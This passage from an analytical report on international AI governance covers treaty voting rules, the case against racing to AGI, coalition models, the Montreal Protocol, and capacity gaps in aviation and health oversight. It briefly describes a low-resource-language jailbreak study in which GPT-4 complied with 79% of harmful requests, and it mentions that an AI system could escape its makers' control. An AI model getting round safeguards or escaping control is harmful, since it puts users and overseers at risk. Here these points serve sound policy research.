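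Okolo and Raji found that no global majority country had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by July 2025. They use the term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation. But five Latin American countries had helped negotiate the text, and one of them, Uruguay, has since signed it. Nine global majority countries belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states, or adhered to its AI principles. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics covered all 194 of its members but is not binding.

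These counts measure attendance and signatures, but a state could attend every meeting without changing a word of the draft. Okolo and Raji argue that poorer countries should help originate agreements instead of signing them after others have finished. To judge whether that has happened, researchers would need to trace proposals through successive drafts and see whose wording remained in the final text.

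### One change under each rule

Suppose the standard requires 30 days of examination before a company releases a frontier model, and B proposes 90. A objects because its companies release the most models and would lose the most time. B accepts the delay because it would slow A more. C's models are below the threshold, and D only buys models, so both would gain safety and lose little.

For the rules with a small governing body, we assume a board of three, with reserved seats for A and B and an elected seat for C. For the double majority, A and B count as the richer parties. The club and MIRI's council each consist of A and B.

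| Rule | What happens to the proposal | Would A stay? |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board, simple majority | B and C outvote A; assume the result binds all | Doubtful |
| ICAO council, two thirds | B and C just reach two thirds; A may report that it will not comply | Probably |
| Montreal double majority | Fails, with only one of two richer parties in favour | Yes |
| Basel-style club | Fails for lack of consensus | Yes |
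| Tacit acceptance | Adopted by three to one, then fails because A has 70% of compute | Yes |
| MIRI's Executive Council | A vetoes it | Yes |
| One state, one vote, binding on all | Adopted by three to one | Doubtful |
| ISO/IEC vote | Adopted, with exactly a quarter against, but voluntary | Yes |

The last column is a judgement. A might accept a 60-day delay if leaving meant losing B's restraint as well. But if A left, most frontier compute would be outside the new rule.

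Small details in the treaty's text change several of these results. If the treaty classed C as a richer party, B and C would form a majority of that group, D would supply the majority in the other group, and the proposal would pass. The treaty therefore needs a published test for classing parties, such as national income, that no party can rewrite before a vote.

Tacit acceptance also gives a different result without the 50% rule. If at least two parties had to object to block a change, A could opt out but could not stop the change for everyone. B, C and D would adopt the 90-day period and could refuse A's 30-day certificates, just as governments can refuse the certificates of a ship whose flag state has objected. A's companies would then have to wait 90 days or lose customers in three countries. This is probably the best rule for these four states, because A has a reason to stay and D gets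 some protection. It would work less well if C and D depended too heavily on A's models to refuse them.

The double majority looks weaker in this example than it would in others. If A and B wanted to lower the threshold so that it covered C's models, and C and D objected, the club and MIRI's council would both approve the change, but the double majority would block it because neither of the poorer parties had agreed.

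A could also try to influence the vote with threats, as the United States did over shipping. The proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, so a threat that made C abstain would not block it, because B and D would still have two of the three votes. If C voted against, the proposal would fail with two votes for and two against. A secret ballot would make it harder for A to know whom to punish, but it would also prevent C's citizens from finding out how their government had voted.

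## Getting both leading and weaker states to join

Two of the eight voting rules in the last example might have driven A out of the agreement. But a state can also refuse to join, for reasons that have little to do with voting. A could lose its lead by joining. B may fear that the agreement will keep it in second place. D may realize that it will be safer if A and B test their models, whether or not D signs.

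### What the two leading states fear

The government of the leading state, A, may expect its lead to bring income and military strength. A rule that slows A's developers gives the weaker state, B, time to catch up. The worst outcome for A would be to obey the rule while B secretly ignored it.

B has the same worry about A. It also has reason to fear limits based on what each state already has, such as the standstill that would have held B at 40 units of compute and A at 100. If B expects such limits, it will want to build as much as it can before signing. Negotiations could therefore speed up the race before slowing it.

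Some people conclude that the leader should refuse limits and try to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view and then attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for systems at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A state races if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before anyone else. The case for racing rests on four assumptions:

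1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI when its competitors do not can dominate them.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that position.
4. At least one rival is racing already or probably will.

Under these assumptions, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The numbers below show only which outcomes each state prefers.

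| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 2 each |

A gets more by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each.

Supporters of racing add that advanced AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so it is better to have it early. They also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. These ideas have reached official policy. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race.

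Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and that these would harm the winner too. An AI system could escape its makers' control, or a small group could use it to seize power. A rival that expected to lose the race could start a war to prevent that. These dangers have different causes, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. They also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else, and argue that racing encourages the rival to race. They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible.

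If they are right, the numbers in the table change. Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5 because of the risk of disaster, and that racing together is worth 1. Holding back together is still worth 3, and holding back alone 0. A should now hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than two thirds. A's choice therefore depends on how confident it is about B's behaviour, whereas in the original table A would race however much it trusted B.

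Nobody has measured the risk of disaster or the value of winning, so the paper's version of the game is unproven. But the argument for racing is much weaker against a testing rule than against a pause. Suppose A must examine each model for 30 days before release and leads B by one to two years, as Trump claimed for the United States. Even if B tested nothing, the delay would shorten A's lead by only 4% to 8%, and A's engineers could train the next model in the meantime. If B tested too, A's lead would not shrink. A cap on training would slow A far more, and its government would have to believe the danger was real before accepting one.

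### Barrett's model of who joins

D has no lead to protect, but it has a reason to free-ride, which means to benefit from other states' efforts without contributing. The economist Scott Barrett examined this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No world government can force a state to keep a treaty, so Barrett looked for agreements that states would keep out of self-interest. Such an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

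FAO, the UN's agency for food and agriculture, gives a simple version of the model, in which identical countries share a pollution problem. For AI, one can read "cutting pollution" as "making models safer".

1. Every country gains an amount w from each unit of pollution that anyone cuts. If total cuts are Q, each country's benefit is wQ.
2. A country that cuts q units pays cq²/2, where c is a measure of how expensive cuts are. Each further unit costs more than the last.
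3. A country acting alone stops when another unit would cost it more than it gains, which happens at q = w/c.
4. The members of an agreement also count the benefits to one another. With k members, each cuts wk/c, while outsiders go on cutting w/c.
5. Each country compares its payoff inside and outside, knowing that the remaining members will cut less if it leaves.

With ten countries, w = 10 and c = 0.25, the results are:

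| Members | Cut by each member | Cut by each outsider | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 40 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | – | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When there are two members, an outsider's payoff is 4,600. It would get the same as the third member, so it has no reason to refuse. But when there are three members, an outsider gets 6,200 and would get only 5,600 as the fourth. The agreement therefore stops growing at three members, with about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. All ten countries would be much better off if they all joined, but then any one of them could raise its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

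Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives a short proof that the largest group no country gains by leaving has three members. In suitable units, a country that leaves a group of m members saves (m − 1)²/2. But the m − 1 remaining countries each reduce their effort by one unit, so the country that left loses m − 1. In a group of three, the saving and the loss are both 2. In a group of four, the country saves 4.5 and loses 3, so it leaves. Because w and c cancel out, a more serious problem does not attract more members.

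The number of countries that join a stable agreement depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. FAO reports versions of the model in which anywhere from none to all of them join. However, when many countries are involved, large agreements form only where cooperation would achieve little.

Real treaties often have many more than three members, which economists have called a paradox. One explanation is that large treaties often require little. Harstad contrasts two climate agreements. Under the Kyoto Protocol, 37 countries committed to emissions cuts, and Canada later withdrew. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, which lets each choose its own pledge. An AI agreement could also attract many signatories quickly if it required almost nothing of them.

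Harstad describes a second way to enlarge the group. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement, hoping that it will join the next one. Members invest less in clean technology under a short agreement, because a country that has invested can expect a tighter limit in the next negotiation. The lower investment also hurts the absent country, so it has more reason to join. Similarly, A and B could offer a ten-year agreement if C took part and a one-year one if it did not, although this would help only if C valued what A and B would build or develop under the longer agreement.

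### What changes when states differ

Most of these results assume identical countries. FAO notes that when countries differ, it is easier to see which ones will join, because some gain more than others. But several groups may be stable, and the members have to bargain over how much each should do. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, a working paper on climate agreements, finds that some kinds of difference do not affect the number of signatories if governments anticipate how others will react.

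In a 2001 paper, *International Cooperation for Sale*, Barrett found that payments between countries do little to increase membership in an agreement when the countries are alike. When they are very unequal, the countries that gain most have a strong reason to stay in and can pay others to join.

Inequality also changes how much a state loses by leaving. One of ten identical countries can leave without doing much damage to the agreement, so it still gets most of the benefits. If one of the two states with the most compute leaves an AI agreement, the other will probably stop complying too, and the first will lose everything the agreement gave it. The states with the most compute may therefore be the least able to free-ride, provided they value the agreement.

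### How the ozone treaty reached every country

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known agreement to have overcome free-riding. It originally covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, two groups of chemicals then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and fire extinguishers. These chemicals destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light.

The leading state, the United States, did not need much persuading to join the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, also expected to sell the substitutes.

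The Montreal Protocol needed to bring in countries whose people were only starting to buy refrigerators, so it offered them extra time. Under *Article 5*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty, developing countries with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals may delay the original controls by ten years. The delay allowed their consumption to grow. In 1993, the head of the UN's environment programme warned that it had risen by 54% overall, according to the *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

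The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. They had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members. Members also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but they decided that this was not feasible.

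As more countries joined, non-members had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products that contained them. The trade ban was therefore weak when the treaty had few members, but it made staying out less attractive as membership grew, which is the reverse of what happens in Barrett's basic model.

China and India held back from joining the Montreal Protocol because they wanted money and technology to help them replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Richer members now pay for this through the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London in 1990. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 2009, East Timor became the last of the UN's members at the time to ratify the treaty, and KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* confirms that every country has now ratified it. The treaty has 198 parties, including the European Union.

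The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* gives these totals for 1991 to 2025:

| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Pledged by contributors | 5.14 billion |
| Approved for projects | 4.49 billion |
| Paid out | 3.90 billion |

By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86% of them were complete. It had approved about $350 million for countries that use only small amounts of the chemicals and $3.71 billion for the rest. Most of the money therefore went to the countries whose participation would reduce pollution most, which were not necessarily the poorest. A fund that paid states as a matter of justice would probably divide the money differently.

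The fund is also part of the legal bargain. Under Article 5, developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance and technology. If these do not arrive, a country can notify the Secretariat that it is unable to comply, and the other parties may not start proceedings against it until they have considered the case at their next meeting.

The parties still argue over how much to pay. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Only $360 million of this is new, and the rest is left over from earlier periods. The total is well below the previous three years' record $965 million, a figure given in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2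 billion and $1.7 billion, according to a pre-meeting Ozone Secretariat document. The Secretariat nevertheless called the agreed sum adequate.

Joining the original treaty did not automatically make a state party to its later amendments. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added controls on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it.

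It is hard to say which feature did most to win members. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) credits credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. The timing of China's and India's entry suggests that money mattered too, but the trade bans were starting to take effect in the same years. Not every promise satisfied the countries that received it. Ten years after the treaty was signed, *Widening the gap*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, complained that the parties had never properly dealt with technology transfer.

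### How AI resembles CFCs and how it doesn't

As with ozone-depleting chemicals, a few companies make the important AI products, and other countries depend on them. Most advanced AI chips come from American designers and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on machines from one Dutch company. Governments that controlled these suppliers could restrict trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did to protect the ozone layer. Harm from AI, like ozone depletion, also crosses borders, so a state can benefit from an agreement it hasn't joined.

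The biggest difference is that AI has no cheap substitute. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, and its manufacturer can sell it for much the same price. A developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equally capable to sell instead. This matters less for a testing rule, which lets the developer release its model after testing it and fixing the problems, than for a cap on training, which makes the developer give up the model.

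Leading states have no calculation for AI comparable to the one the United States made for CFCs in 1988. CFCs had no military value, and scientists could estimate how many people would get skin cancer if nobody acted. For AI, the expected harm is uncertain and the benefits of leading may be enormous. Drafters therefore cannot assume that leading states will join out of self-interest, and must persuade them as well as weaker states.

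Two of the treaty's methods would also work less well for AI. A ten-year delay would be far too long because the technology changes so quickly. A trade ban could stop shipments of chips but not the spread of a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What it costs to bring in C and D

The next table gives the value of an AI agreement, in invented units, to each of the four invented states, compared with having no agreement. "Opportunities given up" means what a state could have gained by developing AI without the limits, such as A's income from a longer lead or B's chance to overtake A. The joining column assumes all four take part. The last column gives a state's payoff if it stays out and the other three join.

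| State | Benefit of the agreement | Cost of compliance | Opportunities given up | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 12 | +8 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 8 | 15 | +7 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 9 | −3 | +9 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 0 | −1 | +6 |

If A or B stays out, the agreement collapses and everyone gets zero, so both prefer to join. But their choice depends on how much they think they are giving up. If A's advisers persuaded the government that its lead was worth 21 instead of 12, A's payoff from joining would fall to −1 and there would be no agreement.

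C and D do better outside the agreement. C gets 9 if it stays out and −3 if it joins, so it needs a transfer of at least 12. D gets 6 outside and −1 inside, so it needs at least 7. Together they need at least 19, but A and B gain only 15 between them, so A and B cannot pay for full membership and still be better off than with no agreement.

Now suppose the members restrict trade with outsiders, which would cost C 10 and D 5. Outside the agreement, C would get −1 and D would get +1. Each is 2 better off outside than inside, so a transfer of 2 to each makes them willing to join. A and B pay 4 in total and keep 11.

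A and B might still do better to leave C and D out. They have most of the compute, so an agreement between the two of them might be worth 13 to them. But if C's models were a serious danger, that smaller agreement might be worth only 5, and giving up 4 to get full membership would be worthwhile. Drafters should estimate the value of the smaller agreement before deciding how much to offer.

### The inducements proposed for AI

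Access to chips is the most obvious offer, because C wants them and A can supply them. In a similar business deal in 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. But C keeps the chips if it later leaves the agreement, although they lose much of their value within a few years. The chips may also allow C to train models that need testing, which would add to the risk that the agreement is meant to reduce.

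Access to models is easier to withdraw, since the developer can keep the model on its own computers and close an account. It is also inexpensive for A to provide. But it makes D dependent on A, and its value as an inducement depends on D's alternatives. If D can download a free Chinese model that is almost as good, it will not take on a burdensome duty to get an American one.

Governments could also promise a share of AI profits. "The Windfall Clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The companies would have little to lose by promising this early, while such profits still seem remote. That remoteness also makes the promise a weak inducement for D, which would have to pay its compliance costs from the first year and might wait decades for any money. A treaty could make the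 offer more attractive by adding a smaller fixed payment every year.

Joint research would cost less. For climate change, Barrett (2002) proposed that countries fund basic research into new energy technologies together. He argued that the proposal was attractive mainly because it gave countries a positive reason to take part and did not depend on enforcing compliance. Members of an AI agreement could similarly fund research into testing and controlling advanced models. But the results would be useful to outsiders too, and keeping them secret would make everyone less safe. Members could reserve places on the research teams for their own scientists. C might value these places, but D has no testers and could hardly use them at first. A may also hesitate to work closely with B, because methods for controlling a model can make it more useful.

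The remaining option is to deny advanced chips to states that stay out, as MIRI's draft treaty would. Members lose little if everyone joins, since they never have to carry out the threat. The threat works only if all the main suppliers take part. If B stayed out and sold chips to C, A's refusal to sell would mostly benefit B's companies. Denial also has little effect on a state that makes its own chips, so it can't bring in B the way it might bring in C.

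In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions might lack both credibility and legitimacy. Credibility is a problem because members lose sales when they impose the restrictions. A's chip companies would lobby for an exception if C were a rich customer, and C might stay out of the agreement because it expected them to succeed.

### Whether denying chips is coercion

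The agreement's legitimacy is in doubt because C may have no real choice. C did not create most of the danger and probably had little influence over the text, yet the states that control the chips tell it to sign or go without them. The example supports this complaint, because with trade limits and a transfer of 2, C ends up with −1 whether it joins or not, which is worse than having no agreement. D has much less to complain about, since it ends up with +1 either way.

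Defenders of denial can reply that A has no general duty to sell its most advanced technology. Governments regularly refuse to export dangerous goods to buyers without proper safeguards. Besides, C gets its payoff of 9 outside the agreement only because other states bear the burden of safety, and it is hardly unjust to take away a benefit that others provide.

This reply justifies a penalty of up to 9 for C and 6 for D, which is what they gain from free-riding, but not a penalty of 10 for C. If the members set the penalties at exactly 9 and 6, both states would get zero outside, so C would need a transfer of 3 and D a transfer of 1. The total is still 4, but nobody is worse off than without an agreement. A and B could add a little more from the 11 they have left, so that C and D would gain by joining.

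No government could measure these losses so precisely. But drafters can keep the penalty roughly in proportion by denying outsiders only the chips suitable for training frontier models. They should not cut off the AI services that D's hospitals already use.

The ozone treaty also contains two exceptions that make its trade bans easier to defend. Members must discourage and stop subsidising technology exports to non-members, except for equipment that helps to reduce emissions. An AI agreement could likewise let non-members have testing tools and security software. The other exception allows trade with a non-member that follows the rules and submits data to prove it. Under a similar clause, C could keep buying chips without joining if it tested its models as members do. It would still bear the cost of testing but would not have to accept future changes to the agreement.

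If one state alone decides whether another complies, it might use that power to protect its own companies from competition. The Montreal Protocol on ozone gives this decision to a meeting of all the parties. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let the state under review make its case to every party, instead of having to convince just one.

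## Making compliance possible for states that lack expertise

A clause that lets C keep buying chips if it tests its models as members do helps C little unless it can run the tests. C has ten testers and D has none, so either state could sign in good faith, pass the necessary law within a year, and still break the agreement on the day its duties began.

A government can copy another country's law almost word for word, but it has a much harder time finding people who can examine an AI model, paying them enough to stay, and buying the computers they need. Aviation and health officials have spent years measuring this gap between law and practice, and two economists have estimated what it costs to close a similar gap in trade.

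### How aviation auditors score a state

Every party to the Chicago Convention has the same duty to follow the safety standards in its annexes, but Article 38 allows exceptions. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, must immediately notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Pilots and airlines can then find out where that state departs from the standard.

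ICAO has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains the method. Auditors worked through 790 standard questions in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. They mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory, and drop questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The score, called effective implementation, is:

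effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that answers 490 of 700 applicable questions satisfactorily scores 70%. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure can lower the score as much as a missing inspectorate. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

The global average rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% at the end of 2024, for the 159 states that had received at least one visit or review under the current system. (A paper that the ICAO Council sent to the organisation's 2025 assembly puts the average at 67.71% for the same date.) In July 2026, ICAO put the latest average at 69%. At the pace of the past decade, states would need about fifty more years to reach 100%.

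The average conceals a difference between having a law and acting on it. These are the scores at the end of 2024 for the world and for four of ICAO's seven regions:

| Region | Aviation law | Qualified technical staff | Resolving safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 78.3% | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5% | 59.8% | 37.6% |
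| Western and Central Africa | 82.6% | 61.0% | 35.7% |

Western and Central African states have aviation laws almost as complete as Europe's, but they score only about half as high as European states on fixing known safety problems. An audit of the laws alone would therefore show little difference between the two regions.

ICAO mainly blames staffing. It found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, partly because airlines pay more. About 35% have no effective way to ensure that their safety authorities have enough money. The table only partly supports this explanation, because the staff scores for Europe and for Western and Central Africa differ by just six points. That column mostly measures qualification rules and training, so a state can score fairly well with too few inspectors. Weak enforcement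 can also have political causes.

A state with a low score may be unwilling to comply rather than unable. According to ICAO (2025), six states had unresolved "significant safety concerns" at the end of 2024. They included Bhutan, Liberia and Zimbabwe, but also Russia, which has a large aviation industry. In 2022 Russia chose to put leased foreign aircraft on its own register, a decision that more inspectors would not have changed.

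### The gap between states, and how fast it can close

Individual states differ much more than regions do. For aerodromes alone, ICAO (2026) lists 100% of Singapore's answers as satisfactory, compared with 5.71% of Nauru's and 0.93% of Micronesia's. But Micronesia's figure comes from a 2010 audit, and Nauru's comes from 2008, as does South Korea's 98.25%. Serkan Simitcioglu, who runs ICAO's monitoring work, said in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) that there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results. A buyer would learn nothing from an AI audit of that age, since none of the models it covered would still be in use.

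Small or poor states can do well. Fiji scored 76.25%, above the Asia-Pacific average of 66.6%, according to the Fijian broadcaster FBC News. African Pilot (2026) reports that Nigeria raised its overall score from about 70% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, less than three years later. BAGASOO, a regional safety body for seven West African states, made its experts available to Nigeria before and during ICAO's visit, according to Okeke-Korieocha, an aviation correspondent for the newspaper BusinessDay. Nigeria also analysed the causes of its earlier failures and drew up plans to correct them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the borrowed experts.

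A state's ability to comply can also decline. Among repeat audits over the past ten years, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a state's score rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 in which it fell, by an average of 15.34. D could be no better off five years after a one-off training programme.

Even using the exception in Article 38 takes expertise. To report a difference, officials must first recognize it, which means understanding the international standard, knowing what happens at their own airports, and comparing the two. Only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for doing this, and 80% have trouble identifying their significant differences and publishing them for pilots.

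An AI agreement would benefit from a similar clause. D could give notice that it cannot yet test models in one of its languages, and the other parties would then know what D's approval of a model covered. But D would need help finding its gaps before it could report them.

### Health capacities and the test of COVID-19

The 2005 International Health Regulations require every party to maintain the same core public health capacities, including watching for outbreaks, running laboratories and inspecting arrivals at borders. The regulations took effect in 2007 and gave states until 2012 to build these capacities, with extensions for those that asked. By late 2014, only 64 states had told the World Health Organization that they had finished.

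States score themselves in an annual questionnaire. The average for 2024 was 64%, according to WHO. Richer countries generally report higher scores, and the gap is widest for capacities that need specialists and expensive equipment. Timor-Leste, a lower-middle-income country, gave itself 73% for communicating risks to the public but only 20%, the lowest possible score, for both chemical events and radiation emergencies. WHO's entry for Canada, a high-income country, shows that it reported 100% for all three.

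A self-reported score can also change for reasons unrelated to capacity. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023. Nine states' scores shifted by at least ten percentage points over those years. States do not usually gain and lose laboratories that quickly, so some of the change probably occurred because different officials filled in the form or because officials judged more strictly after a bad year.

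In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19 at the request of WHO's members, concluded that preparedness scores had not predicted how well countries would do. The panel considered outside assessments as well as states' own reports, so states overrating themselves cannot fully explain the failure. It thought the scores had not accounted for political leadership and public trust. The United States had ranked first in a well-known outside index in 2019 and went on to have one of the highest death tolls in the world.

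Death counts are a poor measure of preparedness because richer countries have older populations, which COVID-19 hit hardest, and record deaths more completely. The evidence shows that governments should not have treated a high score as a forecast, but not that laboratories and surveillance were useless. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* records that the questionnaire grew to 15 capacities and 35 indicators after a review in 2021.

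Drafters of an AI agreement could use self-reported scores to decide which states need help, but they should test readiness through exercises. The agreement's secretariat could send a state a mock incident report at two in the morning and record how long it took someone to telephone the hospitals using the affected model. Such an exercise is cheap, and officials would find its result harder to exaggerate than a self-reported score.

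In *Accountability of Member States for Achieving the IHR Core Capacities*, Legge (2025) objects to how other governments responded when states failed to build the capacities required by the International Health Regulations. He writes that critics first blamed mainly low-income countries, and that from 2014 the pressure shifted towards outside inspections, which were initially voluntary. His objection has merit because the regulations required each state to have the capacities but were far vaguer about who would pay, with states expected to help one another "to the extent possible". Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a mechanism to coordinate funding, but it does not guarantee any state a particular sum.

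Richer countries also gain when a poorer one detects an outbreak early, and the same would be true of problems with AI. If D's hospitals were the first to notice that a widely used model gave dangerous advice, a prompt report from D would protect patients in A. A's government therefore has a selfish reason to help pay for D's staff.

### The price of trade rules

The agreements that created the World Trade Organization in 1995 required members to adopt common rules on valuing goods at customs, on food safety and animal and plant health, and on intellectual property. In *Implementation of Uruguay Round Commitments* (1999), World Bank economists J. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated that a typical developing country would have to spend about $150 million (roughly $300 million in 2026 prices) to implement these three sets of rules. That was more than a year's development budget in many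 of the least developed countries.

The $150 million estimate is based on World Bank projects. Argentina had spent over $80 million on raising its animal and plant health standards to sell food abroad, Hungary over $40 million on slaughterhouses alone, and Mexico over $30 million on intellectual property. These countries were richer than most of those the estimate covers, and the projects sometimes did more than the trade rules required. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to scale and shouldn't be read as the cost for any one country.

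Finger and Schuler also criticized the rules for largely describing what rich countries already did, a criticism that holds whatever the exact sum. Rich countries had little to change, while poorer ones had to spend scarce money on problems that were often not their most urgent. An AI standard written around the practices of A's laboratories would divide the costs the same way, even if every party had the same duties.

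The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017 and aims to speed goods through customs, lets each developing country sort its duties into three categories. The country performs category A duties at once, category B duties from a later date, and category C duties only after a transition period and once it has received help to carry them out. Poorer countries can therefore accept the whole text without promising something they cannot yet do. But a government may put a duty in category C because it would rather not perform it, and donors may be slow to provide the help.

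An AI agreement could use the same categories but would need much shorter periods. Deadlines for help, which the nuclear treaty lacked, would also matter. Without a named donor and a date, D could remain in category C indefinitely without anyone being at fault.

### What D has to be able to do

Even without frontier developers, D needs people who can do four jobs.

- **Read an evaluation.** D's officials must be able to tell whether A tested the version now on sale, how many attempts the testers made, and whether they tried to get around the model's safeguards. A statement that a model "passed" is of little use without these details.
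- **Test a model in D's own languages.** This requires fluent speakers who know what counts as dangerous advice in a local clinic or bank. They do not all have to be engineers.
- **Receive and act on an incident report.** D needs a contact who answers at any hour, a list of the important services that use each model, and legal power to disconnect it.
- **Supervise data centres.** Officials need to know who owns the chips, who rents them and roughly how much computing each customer does. D has only small installations at present, but a foreign company could build a large one within a few years.

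D may struggle most to recruit and keep people with the necessary expertise. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and note that many universities in poorer countries lack computing equipment and specialised teachers. A graduate in D who can interpret an evaluation can probably earn several times more at a company in A. Aviation authorities lose inspectors to airlines for the same reason, but an AI tester may be able to work for a foreign employer without leaving home.

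### The help on offer

The UN has plans to build AI expertise but little money committed to them. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's report from later that year, proposed a network of centres to train officials and share computing power and data, and a global fund for countries that cannot afford these. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists a later report by the Secretary-General on how to finance such work, whose title includes the word "voluntary".

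In February 2026 Guterres gave a target of $3 billion for the fund, which would pay for a great many testers. But the proposals cover skills, data and computing for development in general, and a government could reasonably spend its whole share on farming or school software. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg before the Bridgetown summit that he wanted the summit to indicate what capacity countries need for evaluating AI and to make the case for funding it. A drafter who wants D to have testers should reserve part of the money for them.

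Joint testing by safety institutes is smaller but already under way. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, institutes and government bodies from nine members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

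The automated judge's reliability also varied, which may be the more troubling result for D. A model that is weak in a language may give a bad answer in it, and another model with the same weakness may then mark that answer as safe. D therefore cannot machine-translate A's automated tests and trust the score.

An earlier experiment shows how large the differences can be. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4. The model complied with 79% of the requests when an attacker could try several of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have since worked on this weakness, so the figures do not describe current systems, but they show that a model that looks very safe in one language can be unsafe in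 another.

Testing in a local language need not cost much. If a tester takes five minutes to judge an answer, 600 answers take 50 hours, or a little over a working week. A would have to find and hire speakers of D's language, while D has millions of them. D could therefore trade its language results for A's technical ones, contributing to the testing system as well as receiving help.

### Three ways to find the missing testers

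Suppose compliance takes 40 testers in each state. A and B have enough, but C is 30 short and D is 40 short.

The comparison below uses four invented assumptions. A tester costs $200,000 a year, including computers and support. Of the 40 testers, 25 run general tests on models, which would give the same results in either country. The other 15 do the four local jobs listed above. Each state can recruit ten qualified people a year.

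If C and D each built a national team, they would need 70 new staff. If they shared one regional team of 25 for the general tests and had 15 local staff each, they would need 45 new staff, because C already has ten of the required 55. If they accepted A's results for the general tests, they would need only the 30 local staff, which is 20 more than they have now.

| Arrangement | New posts | Added cost per year | Fully staffed if nobody leaves | Fully staffed if a quarter leave each year | Independence from A |
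|---|---|---|---|---|---|
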